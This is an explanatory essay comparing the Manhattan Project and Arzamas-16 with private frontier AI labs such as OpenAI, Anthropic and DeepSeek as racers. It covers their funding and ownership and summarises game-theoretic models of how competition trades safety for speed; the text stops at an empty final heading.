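# State weapons programs and private AI laboratories as participants in a technology race

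## The two kinds of organisation being compared

A technology race is a contest in which several organisations try to be first to the same technology. Governments ran the best-known race of the twentieth century, for the atomic bomb. The United States built the first bombs during the Second World War in the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949 with a bomb from a secret laboratory, Arzamas-16. The present race, to build ever more capable artificial intelligence (AI), is mostly among companies. Politicians, researchers and company leaders often compare the two races, and some of them want the US government to start a Manhattan Project for AI.

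A general running a state weapons program spends public money and answers to a head of government, while the chief executive of a private AI laboratory has to keep investors and customers. Differences like these can change how much each gains by hurrying, but comparisons of the two tend to focus on what a bomb or a very capable AI can do.

### What makes a contest a race

A race needs a prize that the winner gets and the losers do not. Most competition has no such prize. Two bakeries on one street, for example, can both stay in business, and it hardly matters which opened first. A race harms safety only if participants can go faster by taking less care. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of competition in AI, includes a simple version of this trade-off. Each participant must complete a fixed number of development steps. Those that follow safety procedures incur a cost and move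 at a speed of 1. Those that skip the procedures move faster than 1 but risk a setback, and the risk grows in proportion to how often they skip them.

In that model the setback hits only the participant that took the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier described a race in which a disaster hits everyone. In their model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, safety slows development and the fastest developer wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its own level of safety, and it enjoys the prize only if it does. Each firm can raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much a participant minds losing. An enmity of 0 means that a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own, and an enmity of 1 means that it is as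 bad as the disaster.

A race participant is an organisation that gains from reaching a technology before its rivals and can trade caution for speed. A regulator is not a participant because, although it may affect the pace, it gains nothing from reaching the technology first. A chip maker that sells to every competitor profits whoever comes first, so it is more a supplier than a participant.

Pacing, the opposite of racing, means that a lab deliberately advances AI capability more slowly than it could. A lab that paces itself alone gives up some of its chance at the prize, so many proposals for slowing down involve a speed limit that binds every participant at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) measures a participant's reluctance to wait by its racing hurdle, which is the cut in disaster risk it demands before accepting one more month of delay.

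There is some experimental evidence that position in a race affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Risk preferences alone did not explain the pattern. The participants did not have to answer to an army or to shareholders, so the experiment does not show whether a government and a company would respond alike.

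Writers on AI disagree about who is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the racers as countries, presumably the United States and China, whereas the windfall-clause paper refers to firms. Both can be true, since a company can race its domestic competitors while its government worries about a foreign one. Not every AI project is part of the race. A 2020 survey cited in the *Triple Risk* paper found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, but only a handful of organisations now build models near the frontier.

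A state weapons program is a weapons effort that a government funds, directs and owns, even if contractors do the work. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time.

### The Manhattan Project and Arzamas-16

The American bomb effort began slowly. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that fission might lead to a new kind of bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist. In 1941 a British committee unanimously recommended building a bomb and sent its findings to Washington, where Briggs locked them in a safe.

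Roosevelt approved a faster atomic program in October 1941. In June 1942 he approved plans for large-scale construction, which his science advisers had justified by the fear of a German bomb. The government had controlled the program from the start, so government control alone cannot explain why it sped up. The acceleration owed more to fear of a rival and, from December 1941, to being at war.

In August 1942, the US Army created the Manhattan District to run the atomic bomb project and named it after the location of its first headquarters. General Leslie Groves directed the project from that autumn until the end of 1946. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, about $28 billion in 2025 prices. The money came from appropriations, the sums a legislature grants to a government program.

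More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost went into building and running the plants that made fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium that explode in a bomb. The uranium came from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the plutonium from Hanford, Washington. Most of the project was heavy industry, although its best-remembered site is Los Alamos, New Mexico, the laboratory that designed the weapons under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, imposed compartmentalisation, which meant giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks.

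Los Alamos tested a plutonium device on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Army controlled the weapons complex until January 1947, when a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over.

Arzamas-16 was the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos rather than of the whole Manhattan Project, since the plants that made the plutonium were elsewhere. The Soviet government founded Arzamas-16 in 1946 as a design bureau, KB-11, in the town of Sarov, which it closed to outsiders. The code name "Arzamas-16" came from a town some distance away. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb, which the bureau's scientists tested in August 1949, closely followed an American design.

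Both laboratories stayed open after their countries had the bomb. Arzamas-16 went on to develop thermonuclear weapons, and the physicist Andrei Sakharov worked there for nearly twenty years. It is now an institute of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, and had about 20,000 employees in 2023. Los Alamos also still designs nuclear weapons.

### The frontier labs

The leading American labs have quite different owners. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* restates its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

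The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business but owns only part of it. In the reorganisation of October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The Foundation kept 26 percent, according to The American Bazaar, and the remaining 47 percent went to current and former staff and outside investors. Those shares will have shifted since, because OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The company has not yet sold shares to the public, but is expected to do so in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

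Anthropic sells the Claude models, which it promotes for coding and other professional work. It went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the stock and Google 13.4 percent, but according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), their shares carry no vote on general matters. The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four.

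Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. According to experts cited in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure public benefit.

Other American labs are part of larger businesses. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, merged in February 2026 with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta builds AI for its social networks and its assistant. Alphabet and Meta can fund research from advertising revenue, so their labs depend less on outside investors than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

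China's labs show a similar range. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models in-house, and Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi chatbot. DeepSeek is best known for models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, at first funded the company through his hedge fund. It received its first outside funding in June 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share himself and that the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top backers.

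State investors supplied about 27 percent of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round, that autumn, compared with 2 percent in the first, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Information. These investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom and a national AI fund. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) cites company records that put the second-round investors' combined stake at 17.3 percent, so the state's part of that round comes to a little under 5 percent of DeepSeek.

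Some companies have a financial stake in more than one of the competing American AI labs, whereas no government in the bomb race had one in a rival's weapons program. Google owns part of Anthropic while its sister company builds Gemini. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and, according to Zinner, bought Anthropic shares in November 2026. An owner with money in two competitors loses less when one of them beats the other.

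### Where the two types overlap

Neither type is purely public or purely private. Private firms and universities did much of the Manhattan Project's work under the American government-owned, contractor-operated model, in which the government pays for and owns the plant while a contractor supplies the workforce and manages the site day to day. The War Department had turned to this model in 1940, when its own arsenals could meet only about five percent of the expected need for munitions. Private manufacturers already had managers and technical knowledge, and they could hire without following civil-service rules.

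The Manhattan Project extended the model to nuclear production. The University of California operated Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford reactors. At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman each operated a uranium plant. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the model standard for the American weapons complex, and sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories still use it. No private contractor managed Arzamas-16, because the Soviet state owned industry as well as the laboratory.

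The Manhattan Project was a state weapons program because the government owned the result and directed its use, regardless of who employed the engineers. Contractors such as DuPont were not independent participants in the race. DuPont could not keep the plutonium or offer it to another buyer, and the president decided whether to use the bomb.

AI companies work for governments. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI also explored giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

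A lab with a defence contract is still a private lab, because the company owns the model weights and can sell the same model to a bank or a school. A lab in which the government holds a small stake is also still private, unless the stake comes with power over what the company builds. Soft nationalisation, in which a government controls a lab's decisions without owning the lab, is harder to classify. In the wartime arrangement, by contrast, the state owned the plant and a company ran it. A softly nationalised lab would have private shareholders but answer to the government, and its incentives could resemble those of either type.

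The table compares the two types in their usual form.

| Point of comparison | State weapons program | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Appropriations or another grant from the state budget | Investors, parent companies and customers |
| Rewards | A weapon for the state; standing and careers for those who deliver it | Revenue, a higher share price and influence over the technology |
| Authority to stop | The head of government, acting through officials and commanders | Executives and the board, within the law |
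| Staff and secrets | Security clearances, compartmentalisation and closed sites | Staff who can leave for a rival; trade secrets and guarded model weights |
| State control | Ownership and direct command | Regulation, contracts and sometimes a shareholding |

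## How a racer's motives enter a model of the race

Funding, rewards and state control affect safety only if they change how much caution a race participant will give up to get ahead. Economists and political scientists have modeled that choice mathematically. Some call their players states and others call them firms or teams, but the algebra is much the same. A government would differ from a company mainly in the model's inputs, such as how much it gains by winning and how bad it considers defeat.

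### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed. Each of n teams is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s, regardless of the other teams' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

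The maximum µ measures how much skill, rather than risk-taking, decides the race. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That rarely makes up for a lack of skill if µ is 10, but it always does if µ is 0.1.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Only relative values matter here, so e is the ratio of the team's loss if a rival succeeds in its place to its loss if there is a disaster. Enmity in this sense requires no hatred. A company that cares only about its share price and would go bankrupt if a rival won has an enmity of 1, because its shares would be worth nothing after either a defeat or a worldwide disaster.

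People at war can have a lower enmity than that. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project leader, heard that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the oceans. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, quotes his memoir: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of humanity. Compton later agreed to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the chance so exactly, but the remark still implies that Compton considered a German victory much closer in value to an American one than to the end of the world.

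In the simplest version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With nothing to tell the teams apart, they all choose the same s in equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing its choice. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

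1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because the AI works with probability s and the team values its own success at e more than a rival's. The cut therefore brings a gain of εse/µ.
3. In the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That is a loss of ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it rises with enmity and the number of teams and falls as skill becomes more important.

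Teams usually know something about their own capability. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. A strong team expects to win even if it takes precautions, whereas a weak team can hope to win only by taking risks. The strongest team still wins, because the weaker ones do not cut safety by enough to overtake it.

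If every team knows every capability, the leader's choice depends on the gap Δ between itself and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, so the leader can safely raise its safety to Δ/e without losing its lead.

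In an example with three teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, teams without any information each choose a safety of 1/3, and the risk of disaster is 67 percent. With private information, the winner's capability averages 3/4 and its safety averages a third of that, or 1/4, so the risk is 75 percent. With public information, the gap between the top two teams averages 1/4, so the leader's safety also averages 1/4 and the risk is again 75 percent.

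Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers all three figures, though by very different amounts. The table also gives results for µ = 3, calculated from the same formulas.

| Maximum capability µ | Enmity e | Risk, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 7% | 22% |

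### Why secrecy sometimes helps

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk of disaster whatever the teams know, because each team gains less by overtaking a rival but would lose just as much in a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that merging projects or sharing discoveries might reduce enmity.

Secrecy has no such constant effect, because it changes which races are dangerous. When capabilities are private, only weak teams cut corners, so the winner is likely to have done so only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is likely to have cut corners if the top two teams are close in capability. As µ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ, while the chance that the top two are close shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ. This is why secrecy is safer in the rows for µ = 3. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, openness is safer, since a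 leader that can see it is well ahead has less need to cut corners.

Armstrong's model assumes that the highest-scoring team is certain to win, which is a strong assumption about research, where luck also matters. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) gave each of two states a probability of winning that depends on its lead, and called the strength of this link decisiveness. They found public information safer than private information except when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, private information becomes safer above a decisiveness of 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 percent chance of winning.

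Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In October 1957 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But information can also speed up a race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, also in October 1957, the United States learned that a close rival had just gone ahead, and President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite project a priority. Both cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose them as illustrations.

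In all these models, the participants choose only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that keep developing until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology raises a firm's profit but also the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which the proportional gain in profit from further progress falls below the added risk. If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each firm doubts that its rival is rational enough to stop, both may race on until disaster is certain. Openness about stopping therefore differs from openness about capability, because a participant may hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind but has less reason to continue if it learns that its rival has stopped.

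### When participants want different things

The teams in Armstrong's model all have the same level of enmity, but a race between a government and several companies would probably include very different motives. Polborn's model allows for this by letting each player put its own value on winning. Each player also decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

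In every equilibrium in which players do not randomise, they all adopt the same restrictions. A player that is more careful than the least careful one gives up some chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. The player that values victory most determines which levels of restriction can last. Polborn also finds that if a small technical advantage is decisive enough, all players drop all restrictions, even when they care far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

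If this is right, the average motives of governments and companies matter less than those of the most eager participant. A single determined company or government could undo the others' caution. But this depends on every participant's technology being able to cause the catastrophe. In Armstrong's model only the winner's can, so a cautious leader with a comfortable lead still makes the race safer.

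### The size of the prize

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the size of the prize a separate parameter in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into stronger models. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent and lets the labs choose the research share, which determines their speed.

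A slower lab spends more months with dangerous systems, but it knows more about safety by the time it reaches each new level of capability. Under Gan's main assumptions, the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe, and adds it up over the whole period. A total of 1.39, for example, means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The racing hurdle for a month's delay is a reduction in this total.

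For labs that race one another, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, is the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by coming a month later. κ (kappa) is roughly the proportion by which each month of lead improves a lab's odds against a rival. The prize share, π, is the winner's prize as a fraction of the labs' combined value if there is no catastrophe. The labs keep the rest of that value whoever wins.

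The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier with the hazard it adds. The lab gains r from the shorter wait and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Its own models account for only one Nth of the industry's total hazard, so it stops speeding up when one Nth of the hazard avoided by a month's delay equals r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle.

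Under a common rule, all the labs speed up or slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change. Because of this, and because the full hazard counts, the hurdle falls to r.

The main calibration has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Discounting and the uncounted hazard add 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent to the hurdle, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. A racing lab will therefore wait only if it gains about 8.3 percent a month, which in hazard terms is a cut of 0.083. Under a common rule, 0.25 percent is enough. Such a difference can arise even when the contest is not winner-take-all. A lab with a year's lead over two level rivals has only a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

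The racing labs spend half their computing power on research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule would cut research to 0.06 percent of computing power, delay the finish to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6 percent. If the labs still chose separately but a lottery awarded the prize, the risk would be 12 percent. The contest therefore appears to explain most of the danger, although its share depends on which cause is removed first. If each lab first had to take into account all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

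Gan also changed the prize share while holding κ fixed. In this model, a lab keeps some value if it loses but has nothing after a catastrophe, so each prize share can also be converted into a value of Armstrong's enmity parameter.

| Prize share π | Equivalent enmity e | Racing hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
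| 0.5 | 0.75 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 12% | 95% | 81% |

The risk rises less between the last two rows because the labs have reached the limit of 95 percent of computing power for research, with the other 5 percent reserved for safety. A smaller prize has a larger effect. At a share of 0.25, the winner's prize only equals the value that each lab keeps anyway, and the labs slow down considerably.

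These figures describe a hypothetical scenario, not real labs. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the prize share and then chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the calculation shows how much a head start would have to be worth for labs to go that fast. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the racing hurdle would be 1.7 percent a month instead of 8.3, and a common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

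Customer revenue is also missing. The labs in Gan's main scenario spend 45 percent of their computing power on customers but earn nothing from them in the payoff they maximise. This is a serious gap in a comparison with governments, because customers are one of the main differences between a company and a weapons program. It is hard to say whether customers would make a lab move faster or slower. A lab that earns well from its present model can wait longer for the next one, but if customers leave for whichever model is best that month, a lab that delays loses sales as well as the prize.

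### Racing when winning has negative value

Armstrong's model has no outcome in which nobody builds the AI, so it cannot show whether the participants would prefer that. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) considered firms that might prefer it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

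The model has a critical market size, which appears to be a number of firms. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the market is smaller than this, but in a larger market achieving AGI has a negative expected value and firms race anyway. According to Dziuda, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

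Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm values its own safe AGI at 5, a rival's at 0, a world without AGI at 0 and a catastrophe at −10, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, and losing is worth −4. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, it wants to be first. Its enmity in Armstrong's sense is only a third, so rivals don't have to be bitter enemies to end up in such a race. If the firm also believes that it would be more careful than the others, as many developers probably do, it has even more reason to race.

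*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result. It describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe does not deter them, since they would suffer it whoever caused it. It makes the region larger, because firms then expect to lose by more of the races they would enter anyway. The paper suggests sharing the prize or making firms privately liable for unsafe deployment. Liability would probably restrain governments less than companies, because governments are harder to sue.

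In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the race more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical market size. With fewer firms, extra resources can make the race safer because the firms put some of them into safety.

### Where governments and companies would differ

Funding affects the discount rate r and the resources available to each participant. Investors who want their money back soon might raise r, as might a legislature that expects results before the next budget. In Gan's calibration, however, impatience matters little compared with the prize. The discount rate would have to rise from 0.25 to 3 percent a month (more than 40 percent a year) to double the racing hurdle on its own.

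Rewards affect e and π through how much better first place is than second, so a large reward for winning need not make a race dangerous if the reward for second place is also large. An AI company that loses the lead may still have a profitable business, just as the Soviet Union gained a great deal from the atomic bomb despite building it second.

The racing formula does not include the authority to stop, which matters because somebody with authority over every participant could impose a common rule and lower the hurdle to r. One lab slowing down alone cannot do that. A government might have that authority over the companies in its own country, but two rival governments would have to agree on a rule.

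Secrecy affects κ as well as what participants know about one another. Staff who change employers take ideas with them, which shortens a head start and makes it less valuable. Gan finds that in the extreme case, where every lab publishes its findings immediately, labs slow to the pace a common rule would set because none of them can get ahead. A closed weapons laboratory protects its lead better, so each month gained is worth more to it.

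State control could change whose losses a racer counts. A company that maximises shareholder value ignores most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, while a government might count the lives of all its citizens. That would make a disaster worse for the government and lower its enmity. But the government might also count the loss of national independence if a foreign rival won, which would raise its enmity. Enmity and the prize are inputs to the models, so the models don't determine whether either is larger for governments or for companies.

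## Government appropriations and private capital

The US government first paid for atomic research in February 1940, when it spent $6,000 on experiments with graphite and uranium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a 1942 plan set aside $54 million for the Army's engineers and about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. That December Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt, sent him a report that itemised $500 million of spending. Roosevelt approved the project, which eventually cost about four times that amount.

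### How the War Department hid the bomb budget

The US government can spend only what Congress appropriates, so the War Department had to ask for the money without explaining its purpose. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Patterson (1945) told his superior, Henry Stimson, that the money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from a fund Patterson supervised called "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, Patterson and the Army's chief of staff told a House subcommittee that these requests were so large because of a secret project. Stimson had also spoken to the Speaker and other House leaders. According to the National Constitution Center, congressional leaders hid the funds in larger bills and told other members that the project was part of the war effort and should not be questioned.

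In February 1945 the Expediting Production fund ran short, and Patterson asked another House subcommittee for permission to move money into it from elsewhere in the War Department. He said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, that the president had ordered it, and that it was very important for winning the war. He declined to answer several other questions, but the subcommittee showed no sign of opposing the transfer.

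The project, which employed about 120,000 people by then, was too big to hide completely. Members of Congress heard rumours of waste from their constituents. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, wanted to look into the plant at Hanford until Stimson asked him not to. Patterson had talked Albert Engel, a Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, out of a visit in 1944, but in February 1945 Engel threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson advised Stimson to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, and to let a few discreet members of Congress tour the main sites. Engel and four colleagues visited Oak Ridge that May.

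Engel could oversee the work as a building project and ask whether the Army had overpaid for housing, but he could hardly judge whether the country needed a weapon that nobody had described to him.

The secrecy also created a risk for the project's leaders, who would have to account for the money after the war. James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of a bomb, and that failure would bring relentless investigation. (His figure is higher than Patterson's, perhaps because it included money committed but not yet spent.) General Groves recalled in his memoir that Jack Madigan, an adviser to Patterson, had said that nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, but that Congress would investigate nothing else if it failed.

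Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, justified the bomb as a way to win the war sooner and save American lives and money. That justification expired with the war, which gave the project's leaders a deadline even though no appropriations bill had set one. It is hard to tell how much this hurried them. The work did not slow when Germany surrendered in May 1945, as one would expect if they feared an investigation, but the war against Japan was also reason enough to continue. The physicist Leo Szilard, who tried that month to persuade Byrnes of the bomb's dangers, remembered Byrnes asking how Congress would fund atomic research later if it saw no results for the money already spent. At least some of those in charge were therefore thinking about a possible investigation, though it was probably not their main reason for keeping up the pace.

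### Beria's Special Committee

Soviet leaders did not have to deceive a legislature to fund their atomic project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's State Defence Committee created a Special Committee to run the project under Lavrenty Beria, head of the NKVD, the interior ministry that ran the prison camps. The founding decree let the committee determine how much money, labour and material the project needed, and barred other organisations from asking for information about the work. One member, Nikolai Voznesensky, ran the state planning agency, Gosplan, so he both helped decide how much the project would get and had to find the resources.

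The Soviet atomic project depended less on money than on priority for materials. In the planned economy, a factory director with money but no allocation could not get copper or steel, which were both scarce after the war. A decree from the top leadership put the atomic project ahead of everyone else, including people rebuilding bombed cities. Prisoners did much of the construction work. Bread rationing lasted until December 1947, and a famine in 1946 and 1947 killed at least a million people by most estimates.

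The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the Special Committee, argued for a cheaper Soviet route to the bomb instead of copying the American one. He left the committee in December 1945 after quarrelling with Beria. The next month Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper ways. The project was enormously expensive for everyone else, but the expense gave Kurchatov no reason to slow down.

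### Private funding of the AI labs

An AI lab has to persuade people to give it money. In a funding round, it sells new shares privately at an agreed valuation. It can also issue convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Once it is ready to publish its accounts, it can sell shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). Customers also pay for its models.

Anthropic has used all of these. It raised $65 billion in a private round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, and still had $131 billion on hand, by the time it published its prospectus, the document that a company must give investors before an IPO. The IPO in November raised another $91.6 billion for the company, and seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price. Both figures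 are before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion in the three months to September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of this was an accounting charge on its convertible notes. When a company becomes more valuable, so do the shares it owes its noteholders, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, again largely because of a one-off charge (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The operating loss is a better guide to what the business costs to run, and it was only $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

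OpenAI's losses are much larger. Its third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but Landymore (*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026) put its operating loss at $10.9 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
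| Operating costs | $17.5 billion | about $20.9 billion (revenue plus loss) |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion, in the IPO | $1.25 trillion, in a private round still under way |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue in different ways, so the first row is only a rough comparison.

### Spending as a share of GDP

The labs spend many times more in dollars than the Manhattan Project did, but the American economy has also grown, so the table compares spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The Manhattan Project spent almost all of its $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, when US GDP totalled about $822 billion. The labs' shares are third-quarter figures multiplied by four and divided by a GDP of roughly $32 trillion.

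| Spending | Calculation | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | $2 billion ÷ $822 billion | 0.24% |
| Anthropic's operating costs | $17.5 billion × 4 ÷ $32 trillion | 0.22% |
| OpenAI's operating costs | $20.9 billion × 4 ÷ $32 trillion | 0.26% |
| Anthropic's operating loss | $0.57 billion × 4 ÷ $32 trillion | 0.007% |
| OpenAI's operating loss | $10.9 billion × 4 ÷ $32 trillion | 0.14% |

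Each of the two labs now costs about the same share of GDP as the whole Manhattan Project did in an average year. But taxpayers bore all the cost of the bomb, whereas customers pay nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs and almost half of OpenAI's. The last two rows are closer to the amount investors have to provide without knowing whether they will get it back, although they leave out the data centres that other companies build for the labs. A similar figure for the Soviet project would mean little, because the state set the prices and forced prisoners to do much of the work.

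### Why compute contracts make it costly to slow down

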